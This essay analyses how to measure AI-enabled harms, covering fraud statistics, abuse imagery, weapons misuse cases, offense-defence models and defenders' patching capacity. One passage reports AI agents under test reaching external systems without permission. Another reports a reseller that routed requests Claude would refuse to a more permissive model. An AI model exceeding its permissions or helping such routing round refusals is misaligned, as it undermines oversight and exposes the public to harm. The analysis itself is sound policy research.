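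Harm is much easier to attribute to AI in the case of child sexual abuse imagery, because analysts can classify whether each image or video is AI-made. The Internet Watch Foundation counted about 265 times as many AI-generated abuse videos in 2025 as in 2024. Some of that increase may reflect changes in where its analysts looked, but such changes are unlikely to explain most of it.

The count still doesn't measure counterfactual uplift exactly, because some of the people who made these videos might otherwise have altered photographs by hand or shared existing material. But few of them could have produced realistic video without AI, so although this kind of harm existed before, it is probably new for many of the people who now cause it. Of the records of common harms, this one gives the clearest evidence that AI has greatly increased the amount of harmful material.

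### Weapons and violent attackers

Weapons cases are rarer, and the people involved usually had expertise already. The 2026 report describes six cases involving conventional weapons, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The Yemeni group used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Within hours of test-firing a guided rocket that apparently failed, the group asked Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

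The report's five biology cases are harder to interpret because all involved working scientists whose research could serve medicine or weapons, and Anthropic doesn't claim any of them intended harm. One scientist was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals. Safety filters on the stronger models limited this researcher to older, weaker ones, which helped mainly with data analysis and planning. Anthropic considers the cases evidence that state-linked researchers want access to its models, not evidence of an imminent biological threat.

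Two other researchers worked on venoms and toxins with little interference from the filters. Anthropic had designed those filters to stop novices from making known weapons, so they offered less protection against experts exploring new compounds. The users the company found were better placed to make new kinds of harm possible.

Attackers acting alone have also consulted chatbots, although the known cases suggest the help added little. On 1 January 2025, a US soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, and OpenAI said the answers contained only public information and came with warnings. That May, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The FBI said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives and that another man had shipped him chemicals.

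In both cases the attacker was the only person who died. The information was already available elsewhere, and in Palm Springs the supplier probably mattered more than the chatbot. A chatbot may still have saved time or made the attackers more confident, but police records can't show whether they would have given up without it.

### What the records leave out

All of these records concern people who set out to misuse AI. In 2026, AI agents under test reached external systems without permission and without any user asking them to, which is a different route to harm.

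A company can observe only what happens on its own service, and good safeguards can reduce what it sees. In one of the biology cases, a reseller built a system that sent requests to a more permissive model if Claude would refuse them. Before releasing an update, the reseller ran a test that failed if any such request reached Claude. Anthropic can therefore find it hard to tell whether a safeguard has stopped attackers or sent them elsewhere.

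Investigators also catch careless attackers more easily. Google Threat Intelligence Group inferred that AI had helped write the login exploit because the code was full of textbook-style explanations and included an invented severity score. Deleting those lines would have left much weaker evidence. A successful attack by a new method can also be missed, because the victim may never notice it or may blame an ordinary hacker. Fraud victims often stay silent because they are embarrassed or don't expect to get their money back.

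Companies have reasons to publish dramatic cases, which show that their investigators are effective and their models are powerful, and to withhold cases they missed for months, which are embarrassing. Most of the conversations remain private, but outsiders can check some of the published accounts against other evidence. For example, the Russian group in the 2026 report matched public reporting on a known espionage group.

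These sources are biased in different directions. Complaints and catalogues of known techniques over-represent familiar crimes because they use existing categories. Anthropic's case studies over-represent unusual crimes, yet they also contain mostly familiar methods. That agreement is good evidence that attackers have so far used AI mainly to amplify harm.

Recorded misuse is much weaker evidence about the next model. The cyber operations in the 2026 report used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. The records therefore provide little evidence about what attackers would do with the strongest models if those safeguards failed, or with an open model of similar ability. Familiar crimes may also have appeared before new ones, as they did with earlier technologies.

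## Why common harms and unprecedented harms are measured differently

Counting incidents works well for harms that happen every day, but it reveals very little about harms that have never happened. If AI doubled the risk of an attack that nobody has carried out before, records of misuse could still show mostly familiar crimes for decades. Evaluators therefore judge unprecedented harms mainly by testing models, while for common harms they can also count victims.

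### What a clean record can show

Surgeons face the same problem when no patient has yet died from a new operation. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them of a simple formula, usually called the rule of three. If a complication has not occurred in n operations, and n is more than 30, its probability could still be as high as 3/n at 95% confidence. The formula comes from finding the probability p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

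(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If nobody has carried out a particular kind of attack in 50 years, its yearly probability could still be as high as 6%, or one attack every 17 years on average. This assumes the risk is the same every year. If AI raised the risk two years ago, only the last two years are evidence about the current risk, and two years without an attack are compatible with a yearly probability of up to 78%.

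The 6% is an upper limit, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such a cautious figure as an estimate may backfire in later calculations. It recommends using whatever else people know about the risk. For example, experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%. If the epidemic killed 100,000 people, that would mean 300 expected deaths a year. An evaluator who used 6% would get 6,000, and would move the domain up the list merely because data were scarce.

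If AI doubled the yearly probability of an attack from 1% to 2%, there would still be a 55% chance of no attack in the next 30 years. One attack wouldn't prove much either, since the chance of at least one in that time was already 26% at the old rate. The table shows how long an evaluator would have to count events to have roughly an 80% chance of noticing a doubling, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. It assumes that events are independent and that the evaluator already knows the old rate.

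| Events a year before the doubling | Time needed to notice it |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | About 900 years |
| 1 | About 9 years |
| 100 | About a month |
| 1 million | About 5 minutes |

Chance is rarely the main difficulty in measuring a common harm. Crime, for example, also varies with the hour and the season, so five minutes of data would not be enough to establish a crime wave.

### Rises that are easy to see and hard to explain

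The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 859,532 complaints in 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives 1,008,597 for 2025, a rise of 17%. If a million complaints were independent, the yearly total would typically vary by chance by about 1,000 (the square root of a million), or 0.1%. Complaints aren't fully independent, because one campaign can have many victims, but even if they came in batches of 100, the chance variation would be only about 1%.

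More people certainly complained, but crime may not have grown by the same amount. Among people aged 60 and over, complaints about phishing and spoofing rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025. Criminals may well have targeted older people more, but a seventeenfold rise in two years suggests that reporting or classification also changed.

AI's share is even harder to establish. The FBI has no count of AI-related complaints for 2023 or 2024. In 2025 there were 22,364, about 2% of all complaints, and that number could rise next year just because more people have heard of voice cloning. The FBI infers that many victims don't realise AI was involved, because complaints that mention it account for only a small part of the losses to investment fraud. That is plausible, but the share would also be small if most of those scams didn't use AI.

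Researchers can also look for a change when a new tool appears. *Unintentional Consequences* (2025) did this with weekly reports of cryptocurrency scams on the website Chainabuse. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, reports jumped by about 722 a week and then grew faster than before. The jump is much too large to be chance, but ChatGPT is a doubtful explanation for such an immediate effect. Criminals would have needed time to learn the tool, and many of these scams run for weeks or months before the victim notices. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX also collapsed that month, which may have prompted more people to report losses.

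Phishing records from the same period show no similar jump. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, note that the FBI detected no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023. A count by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit, rose gradually until March 2023 and then fell suddenly. The group attributed the fall to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away domain names. An analyst could conclude that ChatGPT had started a crime wave or that it had no effect, depending on whether they looked only at Chainabuse or only at phishing records.

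A steady level of harm doesn't rule out an effect from AI. Suppose AI lets scammers send twice as many messages, while mail filters improve from blocking 90% to blocking 95%. The same number of messages gets through as before, but without AI the number would have halved. Counterfactual uplift depends on that lower number, which nobody can observe.

### What a test of ability leaves out

Phishing fell after Freenom closed, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer from this that writing emails was probably not what had limited it. If so, a model could get full marks for writing convincing emails yet have little effect on the number of frauds. The effect also depends on whether criminals want to use the model. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect them to adopt AI if it lowers costs, increases scale, requires less skill or helps them evade defences. AI-written phishing seems to do all of these, yet they found that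 observed adoption was still low in early 2025. AI companies have reported much more extensive misuse since then, so adoption may just have been slow.

Fluent writing may even be the wrong thing to test. Herley argued that some scammers write implausible emails on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply and the scammers don't waste time on the rest. A convincing email could attract too many sceptics, but this matters less if a model also handles the replies, because sceptics then take up almost none of the scammer's time. It is therefore more useful to test the whole conversation and measure what it costs.

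Data on real use can make a test score more informative. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of test prompts about self-harm and 15.2% of those about sexual content, a sevenfold difference. But in a collection of real conversations, requests about sexual content were also about 120 times as common. The formula gives about 11 unrefused requests per million for self-harm and 9,000 per million for sexual content, roughly 800 times as many. (The published table has 1,200 for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its own inputs.)

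This correction is much harder to make for an unprecedented attack. A company may see requests about pathogens, but it doesn't know how many come from people who would go through with an attack, so evaluators have to rely on judgement to estimate the harm from test results. For instance, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues put the yearly outbreak risk at 0.3% if 5% of the novices with AI succeeded in a repeat of the laboratory trial, and at 1.3% if half did. They therefore expected a tenfold rise in laboratory success to raise the risk a little over fourfold. Nobody can check these estimates against events, because it would take more than 400 years of counting outbreaks to distinguish the two levels of risk.

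Phishing records gave researchers reason to doubt tests of email writing, but there is no record of AI-assisted epidemics that they could use to spot a bad biology test. Capability tests can therefore seem, without good reason, more trustworthy for biology than for fraud.

The rule of three also applies to tests of a model. If a model fails a dangerous task in all 100 attempts, its success rate could still be as high as 3%, so an attacker who tried 1,000 times might succeed 30 times. Results also depend heavily on the examples and prompts that testers choose, so Bengio and colleagues consider it difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do something dangerous.

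### Domains with convenient tests

OpenAI's "measurable" criterion concerns what a model can do, which is a poor guide to the volume of fraud. Fraud could therefore fail the criterion even though the FBI received more than 450,000 complaints about online fraud in 2025. Nuclear weapons would easily meet OpenAI's standard for severity, but the company left them off its list of tracked domains, partly because secrecy makes the risk hard to measure. It also cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material.

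A criterion like this can favour domains that are easy to test over those that matter more. The wider field seems to have the same tendency. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 covered only known risks defined in advance, and two tested for entirely unforeseen ones. Only 36 distinguished between degrees of severity.

Altered images that fool AI systems, which Brundage and colleagues listed among the new threats in 2018, show that researchers can study a threat extensively even when there is little evidence of harm from it. By early 2025, a 2013 paper that drew attention to the problem had over 18,000 citations, more than 7,700 of them from work on fooling image classifiers. Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case in which attackers had used the main technique to cause harm in a working system. Researchers could easily produce a new attack or defence and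 compare its score with earlier ones, though this convenience was probably not the only reason they studied the problem.

OpenAI has a good reason to want risks to be measurable. A threshold can't trigger safeguards unless someone can tell whether a model has reached it, and if the threshold is vague, a company that wants to release a model can too easily decide that it hasn't. This is a fair reason not to set a hard threshold for persuasion. It doesn't answer Mowshowitz's objection that OpenAI dropped persuasion even from its research list, because a risk can be on that list before there is a finished test for it.

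A threshold can also work without a precise measurement. OpenAI calls its automated tests proxies, and its advisers can add expert studies before weighing all the evidence. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a much weaker finding than a score above a set level. A company could act on fraud when its investigators found, say, 50 fully automated scams in a month. Counting incidents would be too late for a contagious weapon, so an imperfect test of the model's ability is better than none.

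### Getting better evidence

Complaints can help reduce harm even if nobody knows what caused it. The FBI estimates that Operation Level Up, its effort against cryptocurrency investment scams, has reduced potential losses by more than $500 million since 2024, equal to about 4% of the roughly $13 billion that people reported losing to such scams in 2024 and 2025. This is evidence that intervention can help victims, but it doesn't show that complaints can be used to measure AI's contribution.

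Databases of AI incidents don't solve that problem either, because their entries cover harms of such different sizes. OECD's *AI-Driven Fraud Surges Across Financial and Ecommerce Sectors* (2026) is one entry in an incident monitor, but it describes a general rise in fraud against credit unions, landlords and online shops. Counting entries would give that trend the same weight as a single faked phone call.

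Investigators could learn more by closely examining a random sample of complaints. If they found signs of AI in 300 of 1,000 cases, the share among all complaints would probably be between 27% and 33%, not counting any AI use they failed to recognise. Repeating this every year would show a trend that didn't depend on what victims noticed.

For attacks that have never succeeded, reports of failed attempts would be more useful. If failed attempts were a hundred times as common as successful attacks, counting them could reduce the wait in the table from 900 years to nine. But this works only if failures rise with the risk. If AI made attackers more competent, some failures would turn into successes, and the number of failures could fall while the risk rose.

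Criminal forums may give earlier warning than complaints, because people often discuss a tool before they use it. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) studied fraud on Dread, a dark-web forum, and found that 92.5% of AI-related content appeared after ChatGPT's release, in the last 38% of the period studied. AI-related content was therefore about 20 times as frequent after the release as before, not adjusting for changes in the forum's size. The numbers were still small, with 375 matches for ChatGPT and 109 for chatbots sold for crime, such as WormGPT. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), which used forum data from the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, found changes after ChatGPT's release in discussions of chatbot quality, AI search, automated articles and the detection of AI-written text, though much of this sounds like ordinary interest in a new product.

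Prices may be better evidence than talk, since buyers have to back their opinions with money. If the price of a tailored scam message fell from $5 to 50 cents while sales rose, something had probably made the work cheaper. If sales fell too, customers might have given up or started writing the messages themselves with a chatbot. Investigators would need to know both prices and sales, and criminals seldom publish financial records. Lukošiūtė and Swanda recommend adding economic measures to evaluations, but there is little evidence so far that criminal prices are a reliable warning.

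Staggered access could provide the strongest evidence of cause. If a company first released a model in a randomly chosen half of its markets and some harm rose only there, the model would be the likely cause. With 10,000 complaints a month in each half, chance would typically produce a difference of about 1.4%, so a 5% effect would stand out. Cross-border scams would blur the result, so the method suits harms where users and victims live near each other, such as fake intimate images of classmates. OpenAI's framework includes limiting access to trusted users as a safeguard, but the company doesn't seem to have published a comparison of this kind. Staggered access wouldn't reveal a difference within any useful time for an attack that has never happened, but fewer people could misuse the model while evaluators finished their slower tests.

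## Whether existing defences justify less testing

Banks, mail filters, police forces, insurers and courts already deal with fraud, so they can presumably deal with somewhat more of it. Nobody has a routine for an attack that has never happened. If both claims are true, evaluators should test for the novices' weapon and leave the fraud ring to the banks. This argument assumes more than the argument from neglect, which requires only that other people are working on common harms. It also requires their work to be good enough to handle whatever harm AI adds.

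### The case for relying on defenders

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case for relying on society's existing defences. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from phishing, because only the attacker's own software connects the email to the rest of the attack. Mail scanners, browser warnings and staff training work where the attack arrives, and they have been improved over decades of use against human attackers.

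Narayanan and Kapoor's later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, cites the first internet worms as a precedent. The worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and the remedy was better security rather than restrictions on computers. Companies paid people to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and got better at issuing fixes. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the transition was painful, and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

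Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) give a more general account in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They define adaptation as reducing the harm from an AI capability without changing who has it. Society can make misuse harder or riskier to attempt (avoidance), stop an attempt from succeeding (defence) or limit the damage afterwards (remedy). To counter spear phishing, a company could hide its employees' contact details, train them to spot false messages and plant misleading documents among its real ones. Bernardi and colleagues expect adaptation to become more important as training gets cheaper, because controls on developers would eventually have to cover many small ones.

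Neither group recommends less testing for common harms. Narayanan and Kapoor also apply their reasoning to new harms, since they expect controls on dangerous materials to work against bioterrorists with or without AI. They think that if AI develops like earlier technologies, job losses, inequality and the erosion of trust will matter far more than catastrophes. Their essays support the net-new criterion only if one also assumes that defenders against common harms have spare capacity and defenders against new harms have little or none.

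### Whether defenders have capacity to spare

The clearest figures on spare capacity concern software repair, and they are discouraging. The 2026 edition of the telecoms company Verizon's yearly study of data breaches covers November 2024 to October 2025. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), attackers got in through software flaws more often than through stolen credentials for the first time in the study's 19-year history. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* reports that flaws accounted for 31% of breaches.

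Patching slowed over the same period. SecurityWeek reports that the median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43. Organisations patched 26% of the flaws in a US government catalogue of already exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% a year earlier. The typical organisation also had 50% more of these flaws to patch.

Suppose an organisation had 100 such flaws in the first year and fixed 38. With 150 in the second year, it would have fixed 39. Its repair team fixed almost the same number each year, but the number left unfixed rose from 62 to 111. The calculation is rough because it combines an overall share with a figure for the typical organisation. Still, the result resembles the earlier queue example, where extra cases mostly lengthened the overloaded fraud investigator's backlog.

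Attackers can turn a flaw into a working exploit in less than 43 days. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites research from 2017 in which this took about three weeks on average, before AI could do much of the work.

Verizon's researchers attribute the rise in break-ins through software flaws more to slow patching than to AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*. This makes the figures more worrying for anyone who relies on defenders having spare capacity, because defenders had fallen behind before the strongest models of 2026 existed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI to increase the speed and scale of attacks, which would give defenders more work.

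Capacity is harder to judge for fraud. The share of cases that police investigate and the share of losses that banks repay would both help, but repayment moves the loss from the victim to the bank and leaves thieves with the money. Only a blocked payment, a recovery or an arrest reduces what thieves earn. The FBI's campaign against cryptocurrency scams, described earlier, averted only a small share of reported losses, though that figure excludes payments that banks stop by themselves.

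### Large firms and everyone else

Some organisations are much better defended than others, which can't be seen from average figures. Murphy and Stone call the best defended "leading-edge". Google, for example, used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and got it fixed before release. "Trailing-edge" organisations run old software, have few security staff and install fixes late. In a British government survey that Murphy and Stone cite, 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor login and 19% had trained any staff in cybersecurity in the previous year.

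Murphy and Stone argue that a shortage of skilled attackers limited cybercrime more than a shortage of easy targets did. A small hospital may never have been attacked because it was worth too little to attackers, so its clean record doesn't show that it could cope once AI makes such targets profitable. Companies also tend to increase security spending only after a successful attack, and they rarely pay for the harm to customers whose data leaks.

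Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this. They name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as under-defended, and want public investment in testing and protecting them. Narayanan sounded more confident in a set of slides with the same title as the essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, where he summarised society's readiness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track."

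Phone and browser makers give individuals some protection, but mainly against flaws in the software. This does little for someone who sends money to a scammer using a cloned voice. An evaluator who asks whether banks or security teams can handle more crime should therefore ask which potential victims they protect.

### Institutions for attacks that have not happened

Society has prepared for some attacks that have never succeeded, so the other half of the argument also needs qualifying. The three kinds of adaptation apply to the novices' weapon as well as the ring's fraud.

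| | The ring's fraud | The novices' weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Police arrest fraudsters and platforms close their accounts | Suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA and control dangerous materials |
| Defence | Mail filters block messages and banks question payments | Police find the laboratory, or vaccines protect people before a release |
| Remedy | Banks recall payments and insurers compensate victims | Public health agencies trace infections and hospitals treat patients |

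Some of these defences could reduce risk substantially. In the biosecurity forecasts described earlier, experts expected mandatory DNA screening, combined with better protection of AI models, to remove most of the epidemic risk that AI would add. The defences against nuclear weapons are even more extensive, and include an international inspection agency and controls on enriched uranium.

Existing defences are a weaker reason to test less when they have had little practice. A bank learns from thousands of frauds a day which of its checks work, while a public health agency may never have faced a deliberate release of an engineered virus. Natural outbreaks give it some experience, but an attacker can choose the time and place that would do the most damage. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that defenders could get practice by asking trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI and seeing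 which controls stop them. This is also a kind of evaluation that tests the defences along with the model.

### What happens when both sides invest more

Even if AI helps attackers and defenders equally, the balance between them can change. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) show why in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* with the example of a border wall. A wall along half the border does little because invaders can concentrate on the gap, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful.

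They apply the same reasoning to software. Suppose a system has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D. If each side searches independently, the attacker can expect to hold

S = A × (1 − D/N)

flaws that the defender has missed. If each side finds 10 flaws out of 100, the attacker has 9 that the defender doesn't know about. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. At 90 each, the number is back down to 9, and at 100 it is zero. Greater investment by both sides first helps the attacker and then helps the defender, a pattern that Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

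The simple model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search and that discoveries rise in proportion to effort. If both sides use similar AI tools and therefore find many of the same flaws, the defender does better than the formula predicts. But if developers add flaws as fast as defenders find them, the defender never reaches the stage that favours defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider the short-term effect of automation ambiguous for reasons like these.

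Their model also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, which is hard to accept given the patching figures. If defenders fix only a fraction r of the flaws they find, the attacker has A × (1 − rD/N) usable flaws.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Usable by the attacker if defenders fix all they find | Usable if defenders fix half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
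| 90 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |

If half or fewer of the flaws are fixed, the attacker gains whenever both sides search more by the same amount, however much they already search. Faster discovery therefore doesn't make defenders safer unless repairs speed up too.

In other models, defences can become less effective for other reasons. In *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), attackers use AI partly to undermine defensive AI, so a defender who invests more in AI also gives attackers more to undermine, and the defender's initial advantage can shrink. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) finds that a small change in the relative speed of attackers and defenders can matter as much as an exponential change in the number of attacks.

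Small changes in an attacker's chance of success matter so much because they compound across layers of defence, as they do across the steps of a long attack. If an attacker's chance of passing each of five layers rises from 10% to 20%, that is as bad for the defender as facing 32 times as many attacks. Defenders can sometimes respond with little effort, for example by delaying large transfers or requiring a person to approve them.

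Biology may not follow the software pattern. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives a possible reason: even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. If so, extra spending on defence would improve safety less in biology than in software. This is a better reason to test biological risks first than the claim that nobody is prepared for an attack.

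### Early access for defenders in 2026

In 2026 developers tried to give defenders a head start. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April, giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview before any general release. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic and these organisations had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. At a partner bank, the model helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. A tool built around a cyber threat therefore also helped against an ordinary fraud.

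In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, including some in power, water and healthcare. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many rivals would have similar models within six to 12 months, which sets a rough deadline for repairs.

Open-source software, whose code anyone can use and inspect, has been repaired much more slowly. Anthropic scanned open-source projects and reported flaws to their maintainers, who are often volunteers. The May figures come from the programme's public dashboard, as quoted in Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

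| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a fix | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a fix | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and released about three fixes. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the outstanding reports, even if no more arrived. Anthropic had not reported another 30,000 or so candidate flaws, mainly because people have to check them first. Some maintainers had already asked the company to slow down. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* says that backlogs forced the programming tool cURL and the bug-reporting platform HackerOne to close reporting programmes.

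The fix rate somewhat understates progress because recent reports are still within the usual 90 days for repair, some fixes are unannounced, and some reports will prove mistaken. But if defenders really fixed only 12% of the flaws they found, an attacker who found all 100 flaws in the earlier model could still use 88 of them.

Companies repairing their own code have moved much faster. Customers of a separate Anthropic product used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Early access seems to help most when the organisation receiving the warning has the staff and authority to act on it.

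Outsiders doubt some of Anthropic's figures. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected that almost none of the flaws had fixes and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. He also rejected the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Claude's ratings with the maintainers' ratings of the same findings. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity's employer sells information about software flaws, so it has a commercial interest, as Anthropic does, but anyone can check the ratings in Anthropic's published ledger. The large totals are therefore better evidence of how much checking defenders must do than of how much danger the model has removed.

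OpenAI also tried to put defenders first by limiting access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that the company admitted these limits would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to repair their own systems.

### Measuring a harm without restricting the model

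A developer can give security teams early access to a model only if somebody knows that the model's hacking ability warrants it. If the developer stopped testing for hacking because companies already employ security teams, it would have no test results to share with them.

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle of assessing a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and measuring the result. They recommend testing models before release and then releasing them in stages, so that defenders have time to act. As an example of early preparation, they cite two US research agencies that funded work on protecting infrastructure because they expected AI to get better at finding flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise say that well-run tests before release could give defenders more time. They are sceptical that anyone can determine a technology's risks in advance, but a warning can be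 useful without a precise estimate of risk.

A working institution can therefore make a test more valuable. Tests help most when defenders can respond to a threat but would otherwise be slow to notice it. Suppose AI-assisted fraud costs a bank's customers $20 million a month, and new checks would prevent half of that. If a test lets the bank introduce the checks three months sooner, it saves customers $30 million. The test would save nothing if nobody could act on the warning, and little if the bank noticed the fraud just as quickly from customer complaints.

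Much of the case for relying on existing defences is an argument against safeguards, such as refusals and limits on access, rather than against testing. Safeguards burden honest users. A model that refuses to write phishing emails may also refuse to write some marketing, and one that refuses to look for flaws is less useful to the hospital's security contractor. Where mail filters and bank checks work better than refusals, a developer can reasonably leave the model less restricted. Testing does not burden users in this way, though it takes evaluators' time and money.

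OpenAI's framework ties regular testing to thresholds that can delay a release, so when the company dropped persuasion from the framework, it ended both. It could have kept testing persuasion without a threshold. For fraud, that might mean measuring once a year how much it costs to run a complete scam with the newest model, from the first message to the payment, and giving the result to banks.

Evaluators would also need to measure the defenders' capacity. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes doing this for society as a whole, by deciding which shocks it should withstand and then finding indicators of the capacities it would need. A bank could supply a much simpler figure, the share of its investigators' time already in use. If a test shows that a model makes scams ten times cheaper and the investigators are at 40% of capacity, the developer can probably leave the model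 as it is and test the next one. At 95%, the developer has reason to restrict the model until the bank has hired more investigators.
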